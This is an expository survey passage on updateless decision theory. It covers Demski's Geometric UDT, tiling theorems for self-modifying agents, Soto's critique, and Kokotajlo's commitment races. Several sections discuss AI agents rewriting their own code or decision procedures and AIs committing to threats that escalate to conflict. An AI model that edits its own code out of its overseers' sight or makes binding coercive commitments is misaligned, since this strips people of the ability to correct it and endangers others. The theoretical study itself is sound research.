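Under the open-minded rule of Macé and colleagues, an agent uses the prior it should have had, but the rule doesn't specify how to find that prior. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (November 2025) gives an explicit method. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a negotiation. The agreement they would reach determines how much weight each one gets in the choice of policy.

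### Puppies and rainbows

In Demski's example, a superintelligent AI has to learn what humans value. Its designers have narrowed the possibilities to puppies and rainbows, which they consider equally likely. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows. Filling it with puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. The wrong choice is worth nothing. Within three seconds of starting up, the AI can tell which one humans value.

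A UDT agent's policy can depend on what it observes, and here that is enough for it to learn values:

| Policy | If humans value puppies | If humans value rainbows | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Make what humans don't value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make what humans value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

In this table, each hypothesis counts only what happens in its own world. Diffractor gave the name "nosy neighbors" to hypotheses that also count what happens in other worlds. On a nosy version of the puppy hypothesis, puppies are good even in the world where humans value rainbows. If both hypotheses count both worlds equally, the values change:

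| Policy | If humans value puppies | If humans value rainbows | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make what humans don't value | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Make what humans value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

UDT now makes rainbows in both worlds, even after seeing that humans value puppies.

Demski points out that a utility function can score more than the world it is in, because one world can contain facts about another. Someone in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, and mathematics contains a description of both. A utility function that counts the puppies in such descriptions is a nosy neighbor. Beliefs can have the same effect. If Omega creates or destroys puppies in the puppy world depending on what the AI would do in the rainbow world, then utility under the puppy hypothesis depends on the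 AI's behavior in both worlds. Lizard World is a nosy neighbor in the same way.

The designers could give nosy hypotheses probability zero, but Demski thinks human values may well be nosy. A reader suggested having the AI care only that its output in each world matches the values it finds there. This would restore the first table but also rule out nosy values. Another reader disliked Demski's name for hypotheses that aren't nosy, "nice neighbors", because such neighbors wouldn't care if everyone around them was being tortured.

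### The bargain

Demski borrows a solution to bargaining problems from the mathematician John Nash, in which the parties choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains. In 1981, Weerahandi and Zidek, in *Multi-Bayesian Statistical Decision Theory*, had proposed a product of this kind for groups whose members have different priors and utilities. In Geometric UDT, the parties are hypotheses held by a single agent:

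1. Divide the prior P into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on.
2. Find the policy that an updating agent would follow. This is the fallback, π_b.
3. For each policy π, work out how much each hypothesis gains, meaning how much more expected utility it gives π than the fallback.
4. Follow the policy with the highest product of gains.

In symbols, the agent chooses π to maximize

the product, over all hypotheses Hᵢ, of [E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b)]

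Demski suggests EDT with updating as the fallback, or Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. Either way, a hypothesis has more influence on the fallback as evidence for it builds up.

In the second table, the fallback is to make what humans value, which gives the two hypotheses 90 and 100. Let s be the total amount of puppies across the two worlds, from 0 (none) to 2 (both worlds full). The fallback has s = 1, so the product of gains is

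90(s − 1) × 100(1 − s) = −9,000(s − 1)²

This is never positive, and it is zero only when s = 1. More puppies always mean fewer rainbows, so no policy benefits both hypotheses. The AI therefore keeps the updating policy, where UDT would make only rainbows. (Making what humans don't value also has s = 1 and would tie.)

In other cases both hypotheses can gain by trading. Suppose the matter in each world yields 60 for that world's own hypothesis or 120 for the other. The puppy world, for example, might contain material that makes poor puppies and excellent rainbows. The fallback gives each hypothesis 60. If the AI makes rainbows in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow world, each hypothesis gets 120, a gain of 60 over the fallback, and the product of gains is 60 × 60 = 3,600.

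With even odds, UDT would make the same swap. But if the puppy hypothesis has a probability of 75%, making only puppies is worth 0.75 × 180 = 135, compared with 120 for the swap. UDT then makes only puppies, and the rainbow hypothesis gets nothing. The swap still has the larger product of gains.

A reader noticed that the formula also gives a high score when both hypotheses lose. If the AI made nothing, each hypothesis would lose 60, and −60 × −60 is again 3,600. The reader thought an added assumption could easily rule this out, and standard Nash bargaining already includes one. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains that each party first discards any outcome that leaves it worse off than its fallback. Geometric UDT needs the same restriction.

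Demski also gives a version in which each gain has the hypothesis's probability as an exponent:

the product, over all hypotheses Hᵢ, of [E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b)]^P(Hᵢ)

If 75% is on the puppy hypothesis and the AI can divide matter, this version fills the rainbow world with puppies and also uses an eighth of the puppy world for puppies. The puppy hypothesis gets 127.5 and the rainbow hypothesis gets 105.

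The exponents make the result depend less on how the agent divides its prior. If it split the rainbow hypothesis into ten identical parts, the plain product would count the gain from rainbows ten times. In the weighted version, the exponents of the ten parts add up to the original exponent, so the result stays the same.

Multiplying all of a hypothesis's gains by a constant multiplies every policy's score by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which policy is chosen. This answers another worry from the reader who noticed the shared losses, that the exponents would favor improbable hypotheses when the gains are below 1. It also means that a hypothesis can't have more influence on the choice just because its utilities are larger across the board, as it can under UDT.

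### A fair prior and an honest one

The chosen policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would do better under one hypothesis without doing worse under another. A Pareto-optimal policy maximizes expected utility for some prior. Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its value under the puppy hypothesis on one axis and its value under the rainbow hypothesis on the other. If the agent may choose between policies at random, the points fill a convex region, and a Pareto-optimal policy lies on its upper edge. Some straight line passes through that policy's point with every other policy on or below the line. The line's slope gives each hypothesis a weight, and no policy has a higher weighted total than the chosen one. When scaled to add up to 1, the weights are the probabilities in the prior.

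For the second table, they are 10/19 for puppies and 9/19 for rainbows, or about 53% and 47%. All four policies then have an expected value of about 94.7, so the updating policy is among the best. The swap in the later example is best for any prior that gives puppies a probability between one third and two thirds.

An agent that uses Geometric UDT therefore acts like a UDT agent with a different prior. Demski calls the prior the agent believes "honest" and the one the bargain produces "fair". An agent that uses the honest prior may completely ignore the correct hypothesis, however strong the evidence for it.

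Demski thinks the method also applies to uncertainty about which prior is correct, because one can treat the correct values as a fact about the world. A reader asked whether the correct prior would then depend on the agent's values. Demski replied that preferences already depend on both probabilities and utilities, and that under UDT a probability is more like a measure of how much the agent cares about a possible world.

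### What the fallback protects

Because of the fallback, no hypothesis does worse than it would under an updating agent. But any hypothesis can therefore block a departure from updating, even one that is well worth making by UDT's standards.

The driver who sees the predictor dare swerves if she updates. Always daring would be better against a normal predictor but worse against a crazy one. If these are the two hypotheses, she swerves even if she thinks only one predictor in a thousand is crazy. The open-minded rule would have her dare in that case.

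Lizard World causes similar trouble. The fallback is to refuse to pay Omega, and the lizards reward refusal. Paying would lose that reward, so the bargaining agent refuses however small the reward is, while UDT refuses only if the reward is large enough. Bargaining does better against lizards who want agents to do something harmful on Earth, because the Earth hypothesis can block the harmful action.

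In counterfactual mugging, the answer depends on what counts as one hypothesis. If "Omega tossed a fair coin" is a single hypothesis covering both outcomes, paying has an expected gain of $4,950 under it, so the agent pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying only loses money under tails, so the agent refuses. The exponents don't help here, and Geometric UDT has no rule for deciding which possibilities belong together, even though that choice determines which facts the agent is updateless about.

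*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* had already noted that the heads hypothesis has nothing to offer the tails hypothesis in return, and raised the possibility that the agent would pay as part of a larger bargain. Suppose, for example, that a second being asks for $100 on heads and rewards willing payers with $10,000 on tails. An agent that agrees to both offers gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands.

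The same essay has a small calculation that uses a fallback of $0 instead of the updating policy. An agent with $500 gets five offers from Omega, all on the same coin. If it pays k times, it ends up with 500 − 100k dollars on tails and 500 + 10,000k on heads. The product of these two amounts is highest when the agent pays twice (300 × 20,500 = 6,150,000), slightly higher than when it pays three times (200 × 30,500 = 6,100,000). So the agent accepts some of Omega's offers but does not keep paying forever. With the updating policy as the fallback, the baseline would be $500 on both heads and tails, and the agent would refuse all five offers.

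### Are rainbows the right answer?

One reader of *Geometric UDT* thought the AI should make rainbows if both hypotheses count all worlds equally, because it then doesn't matter which world the AI is in, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. The reader suspected that this answer seems wrong because people really want the AI to follow a good process for learning what they value. If so, the designers should have built in that process.

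Demski agreed that the AI should make only rainbows if the even odds are the best description of people's preferences. But if the odds express uncertainty about people's true values, he wants a policy that does well by those values, and he argued that Geometric UDT does better by them, "whatever they are". The reader asked whether this still holds when both hypotheses are nosy.

The second table supports the reader's point. If people truly value rainbows in every world, making only rainbows is worth 200 and the updating policy is worth 100. Demski's claim is right if only the actual world counts, because the updating policy then does as well when people value rainbows and better when they value puppies. In an unfinished draft posted below his reply, Demski seemed to accept that his argument needs an assumption like this, and began to look for another way to justify it.

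Caution is a better reason to choose the updating policy. Making only rainbows is worth nothing if people value puppies, while the updating policy is worth at least 90 either way. An infra-Bayesian agent that assigned no probabilities to the two hypotheses would therefore prefer the updating policy to making only rainbows. Demski mentions this as a possible justification, though it wasn't the one he had in mind.

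### Hypotheses that want opposite things

Demski himself points out a more technical problem. Suppose the AI that could swap puppies and rainbows also considers two further hypotheses, that humans love statues and that they hate them equally strongly. The swap doesn't change the number of statues, so neither hypothesis gains anything, and the product is 60 × 60 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as for the fallback. Changing the number of statues wouldn't help, because it would benefit one hypothesis at the other's expense. The rule therefore ranks the swap no higher than the fallback, even though the swap benefits two hypotheses and harms none. A reader asked whether a single opposed pair is enough to have this effect, and Demski confirmed that it is, unless he had made an error.

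Leaving the pair out would solve this case. But a very broad prior may contain an exact opposite for every hypothesis, which Demski expects to be common with machine learning. Then every policy that does better under one hypothesis does worse under another, so requiring Pareto-optimality rules nothing out. Demski suggests bargaining only within a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes human values. The designers would need a way to choose the coalition without already knowing those values. In May 2026, LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* page still listed *Geometric UDT* as the newest work on the subject.

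## Would an agent keep an updateless policy?

Suppose Omega's coin has landed tails and three agents know it. An agent that updates refuses to pay. A UDT agent pays unless something else in its prior outweighs Omega's offer. An open-minded agent pays if the prior it now thinks it should have had favors paying. The three can agree about what paying leads to but still disagree about whether to choose from the point of view they had before the toss.

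The usual argument for UDT is that an agent that updates would not choose to keep updating. Before the toss, the game is worth $4,950 to an agent that will pay and nothing to one that will refuse. An updating agent that learns of the game before the toss should therefore accept any way of committing itself to pay, such as a penalty clause or a change to its own code, if it costs less than $4,950.

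An agent can want to bind itself even if it never fails to carry out a plan. What philosophers call a "sophisticated" chooser predicts its own later choices and plans around them. It never plans to pay Omega, so it never breaks a plan, but it would still rewrite itself if it could. Soto calls a decision theory stable if it never gains from the ability to make commitments. One reader thought this begged the question, and asked whether instability in this sense is a problem at all. People sign contracts without concluding that their reasoning is faulty. Instability matters more for a program that can edit itself, because it may stop using the theory its designers gave it.

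### What the rewritten agent would do

The self-modification argument supports something weaker than UDT. The agent rewrites itself at a particular moment, using the beliefs it has then. Suppose it does so at noon, and Omega asks for the $100 that evening:

| Situation at noon | Successor of a CDT agent | Successor of an EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has already seen tails | Refuses | Refuses |
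| It hasn't seen the coin, and Omega has already made its prediction | Refuses | Pays |
| It hasn't seen the coin, and Omega will make its prediction later | Pays | Pays |

Once the agent has seen tails, becoming an agent that pays can only cost it $100. A CDT agent sees that rewriting itself cannot change a prediction Omega has already made. An EDT agent treats its own rewriting as evidence that Omega foresaw it. A UDT agent would pay in all three situations.

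The same limit applies to mathematics. The successor may ignore a digit of π that it calculates in the afternoon, but the agent had no reason to make it ignore a digit that the agent already knew at noon.

This limit can be an advantage. The successor's prior is what the agent believed at noon, and an agent that has lived on Earth for years assigns almost no probability to Lizard World. So the argument gives an updating agent a reason to become updateless from now on while keeping everything it has learned, but no reason to return to the prior it started with.

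An open-minded agent is harder to assess because it cannot bind itself against a discovery it cannot describe, though it could bind itself to ignore all discoveries. A defender of open-mindedness replied to Soto that if an agent has specific and weighty reasons to expect harm from staying open-minded, the open-minded rule itself requires it to stop, and that expecting harm without such reasons would be arbitrary.

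### Tiling results for agents that update

A decision theory tiles if an agent that uses it would keep it when given the chance to rewrite itself or build a successor. The name compares repetition over time to tiles covering a floor. CDT fails this test, and UDT should have to pass it too. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski treats tiling as part of the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another.

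Early work on tiling concerned agents that act on proofs, and it ran into Löb's theorem. Suppose an agent takes an action only when PA proves it safe, and wants to leave later decisions to a successor with the same rule. The agent would need to prove that if PA proves an action safe, the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only for actions it already proves safe, so the agent would have to check its successor's actions in advance. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) achieves basic tiling by having the agent prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly.

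Agents that reason with probabilities do not face this obstacle in the same form. In 2018, Appel published a result by Eisenstat about an agent that uses a logical inductor. Each day the agent chooses 0 or 1, and its utility is a known function of the whole infinite sequence of choices. Eisenstat showed that, in the long run, the agent does not expect to gain by letting another program choose for it for a fixed number of days.

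The result holds only under narrow conditions. The other program must follow a sequence of moves that the agent can efficiently work out in advance, so that program cannot react to the world. The agent also needs feedback on counterfactuals, which means finding out how much utility the actions it didn't take would have produced. Here it gets this feedback by putting other sequences into its utility function. Demski points out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an agent on its own rarely has such feedback, though a human supervisor might provide some.

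Because utility depends only on the actions, the setting cannot include a predictor whose forecast varies with the agent's choice. Eisenstat's agent takes the ten-dollar bill and learns to cross Troll Bridge, but it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Appel used a swimmer like Wyeth's to explain why the number of days has to stay fixed. The swimmer has to trust herself to continue after every stroke, and small doubts add up. If she is 99% sure of each stroke, she is only 37% sure of a hundred in a row.

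In *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, Appel tried to avoid this problem by looking only one step ahead. Each day, the agent chooses an action and also the program that will choose the next day. Suppose some rival program looks better than the agent's own rule of maximizing expected utility. If tomorrow's agent can calculate the rival's next move, it can copy the move and keep its own rule, so switching gains nothing. The argument needs four assumptions:

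- Tomorrow's agent can calculate what the rival would do. Otherwise, if the world rewards a dance that the agent only half remembers, the agent may do better by becoming a program that knows the steps.
- The world rewards actions, regardless of how the agent chose them.
- The agent expects as much from "whatever I choose" as from the particular action it will choose.
- Its expectations today match what it expects to believe tomorrow, even after it supposes something about tomorrow's choice.

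CDT violates the third assumption when the agent has to guess heads or tails against a predictor that always foils it. The agent comes to expect a 50% chance of winning with heads and the same with tails, but no chance of winning with "whatever I choose". A reader challenged the fourth assumption, and Appel became less confident in it during the discussion.

The argument also fails if the agent explores, because an exploring agent doesn't always take the action it thinks best. But without exploration, the agent's estimates for actions it never takes may be worthless.

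Neither result applies to updateless agents. Demski observed in 2021 that results of this kind do not cover counterfactual mugging. He wrote in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) that he knew of no tiling theorem for UDT and that its stability was "only a conjecture". He expected a UDT agent with a broad prior to rewrite itself out of ignorance.

### Tiling results for UDT

In March 2025, Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport published several theorems in *Understanding Trust*. They knew of no earlier theorems for UDT.

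Their theorem for UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, has a short proof. The proof assumes that a policy's expected utility depends only on the behavior it produces. For every policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another produces the same behavior without rewriting. The two have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

Demski and his coauthors find this unsatisfying because the agent fixes all its responses in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later self to work anything out. They want a tiling theorem to cover agents that cannot predict exactly what their later selves will do.

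An agent using UDT 1.0 is closer to this, because it chooses each action separately. But it can get stuck on a poor combination of choices, as Alice did when she kept showing every card. It would then prefer to rewrite itself to choose the whole policy at once.

One of the theorems for UDT 1.0 assumes that such traps don't occur. In another, the agent reasons about its later choices knowing only that they will follow the UDT 1.0 rule. This theorem also assumes that the agent coordinates with itself and that each rewrite can change only one response. The agent must also know how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and his coauthors compare this to a chess player who knows the exact value of her next move without having found the move.

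*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this last assumption. If the agent's error about the value of its later choice is at most ε, rewriting can look better by at most ε. An agent that learns the way the boundedly rational inductive agents do can bring its average error down to zero. The main version still requires the agent's choices in different situations to be statistically independent, which is doubtful when the same program makes both choices. The paper also offers ways to drop this requirement, but they either give up the guarantee of a best policy or require the agent to explore.

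The theorems don't resolve Demski's worry about broad priors. They assume that the agent expects the world to respond to its behavior and not to how it thinks, but a broad prior may contain worlds that break this assumption. If the prior gives enough weight to worlds where a being rewards agents for deleting their UDT code, a UDT agent will delete its own.

Stability also doesn't guarantee good behavior. A UDT agent that refuses Omega because of imaginary lizards has no reason to rewrite itself, since refusing has the highest expected utility under its prior.

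Limited computing power is the other gap, because the early beliefs of a logical inductor are close to arbitrary. Demski and his coauthors want a limited agent to act as if it had updated whenever that helps. UDT already does this for ordinary observations when the predictor holds fixed what the agent has seen. They don't yet know how to make an agent reason this way about mathematics, where it is unclear what should count as an observation. Eisenstat has an unpublished modification of logical induction that may help.

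A convincing theorem would cover an agent with limited computing power and a broad prior, in a class of problems that includes counterfactual mugging. The conjecture would be false if such an agent would still rewrite itself in some problem that rewards only behavior. According to his mentor profile at MATS, a research training program, Demski has since turned to studying when one logical inductor should trust another, where both update.

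### Is updatelessness a refusal to learn?

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto argues that every agent faces a trade-off between learning and commitment. Information usually helps an agent choose well, but others can exploit an agent whose actions depend on that information, as a normal predictor can exploit the open-minded driver.

Soto argues that if an agent learned everything first and then decided which facts to use, others could still take advantage of it, because that decision would itself depend on everything the agent had learned. If the decision didn't depend on those facts, the agent would be updateless. There are many partly updateless theories between updating on everything and updating on nothing, and each has the agent ignore different facts.

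Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose earlier "timeless decision theory" prompted Dai to propose UDT, objected in the comments to the picture of an updateless agent as one that refuses to learn or fears information. In his view, such an agent learns by responding to new information as its past self would have wanted. It never needs to stay ignorant, unless some perverse agent is willing to lose out in order to punish it for knowing something.

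Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn, and called talk of being "scared" of information a caricature. The difficulty is deciding in advance which actions should depend on which facts. Agents with different priors will decide this differently, so their policies may clash.

Yudkowsky is right that a single agent, by its own prior, loses nothing by looking at a fact, because its policy can always be to ignore what it sees. But this doesn't show that two such agents will coordinate, which is mostly what Soto doubts. Soto thinks it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent AIs will settle on the same level of updatelessness and coordinate easily. To answer Soto, someone would have to prove that agents with a wide range of priors arrive at compatible policies. Soto's case would be much stronger with an example of two reasonable priors that lead to conflict however long the agents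 think.

### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how such conflicts could start between agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. These agents make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves, so each gains by committing before the other does. An agent loses the race if it learns of the other's commitment while it is still deciding, so "before" need not refer to clock time.

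Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. This helps against an opponent that adapts, but it can be disastrous against another agent that also commits. In the game of chicken, suppose again that a driver loses 10 in a crash and loses 1 by not committing. If she thinks the other driver will yield with probability q, her expected payoff from committing is −10 × (1 − q), which is better than −1 when q is above 90%. If both drivers put q at 95%, committing is the best policy by their priors, with an expected loss of only 0.5. But both then commit and lose 10 each, because their priors were wrong about each other.

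The agents don't have to be aggressive for this to happen. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Say they are dividing 100 units of some resource, and one of them can use at most 50:

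| | AI that can use all 100 | AI that can use at most 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 66.7 | 33.3 |

If each AI has adopted the standard that favors it, they demand 66.7 and 50, which add up to more than is available. Each sees the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war.

Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early may lead even intelligent agents to do so before they are wise enough to notice this danger. They would all do better if everyone thought for longer, but each gains by stopping a little sooner. He also points out that an AI could make a commitment binding just by changing its code, which people can't do.

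A critic compared this to the claim that rational players must betray each other in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and suspected that smart agents would find something better. Kokotajlo agreed that agents who deserve to be called "rational" would probably cope, but he wasn't confident that the AIs people build would be that rational.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) is more optimistic about superintelligent AI and gives its solution a 75% chance of working. The solution assumes that each side can settle on a commitment without accidentally imagining the other so accurately that the other can threaten it. Soto doubts that greater intelligence is enough. As a Go player improves, it gets easier for them to beat a human but not a copy of themselves. Smarter agents may find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to gain at each other's expense.

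Another suggestion is that agents be updateless about observations but update on calculations, so that they never have a reason to avoid thinking about their opponents. If every agent did this, it would remove much of the pressure to commit early. Soto replies that other agents may not give up the advantage of committing before they think.

The optimists would need a procedure for making commitments and a proof that agents who use it avoid conflict even if they start with different ideas of fairness. They would also need to show that no agent gains by committing before the procedure is finished.

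### Commitment as a separate subject

One recent proposal moves updatelessness out of decision theory and into a separate "commitment theory", which studies how agents should bind their future selves. On this view, decision theory is about which choice is rational now, and CDT or EDT may be right about that. Commitment theory's central recommendation is that agents make one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

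The proposal is meant to make UDT's strangest advice easier to accept. In one version of a problem described by the philosopher Will MacAskill, a predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases has prepared two transparent boxes. If you take the right box, it will cover your home in glitter that takes a few hours to clean up. The left box is empty if the predictor expected you to take it, and otherwise contains a bomb. You can see the bomb, which will burn you to death if you take that box.

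Under the prior, a policy of taking the left box carries a one in 10²⁴ chance of death, while a policy of taking the right box almost guarantees the cleaning. An agent following UDT takes the left box as long as death is less than 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning. Critics think it is absurd to call this choice rational. Under commitment theory, you had good reason to make a commitment that covers this case and were extremely unlucky, but the theory doesn't classify taking the left box as rational.

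Commitment theory seems to describe more accurately what the self-modification argument supports, since that argument is about an agent that binds itself in advance. But it has the same limits. An agent that makes the general commitment after seeing tails has no reason to include that toss. The theory also needs an account of what would have happened under a different commitment, so it does not avoid the problem of counterfactuals. And a person, unlike a program, may not be able to keep such a commitment while looking at the bomb.

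For an agent that committed early enough, the two views recommend the same actions, so no comparison of payoffs can decide between them. They differ about Nesov's original case, where you had never heard of the game and had made no commitment before the coin came up tails. If you still have a reason to pay Omega, updatelessness is more than a theory of commitment. Because the coin has already landed, no theorem about tiling could show that you have such a reason, since those theorems are about what an agent would choose to become.
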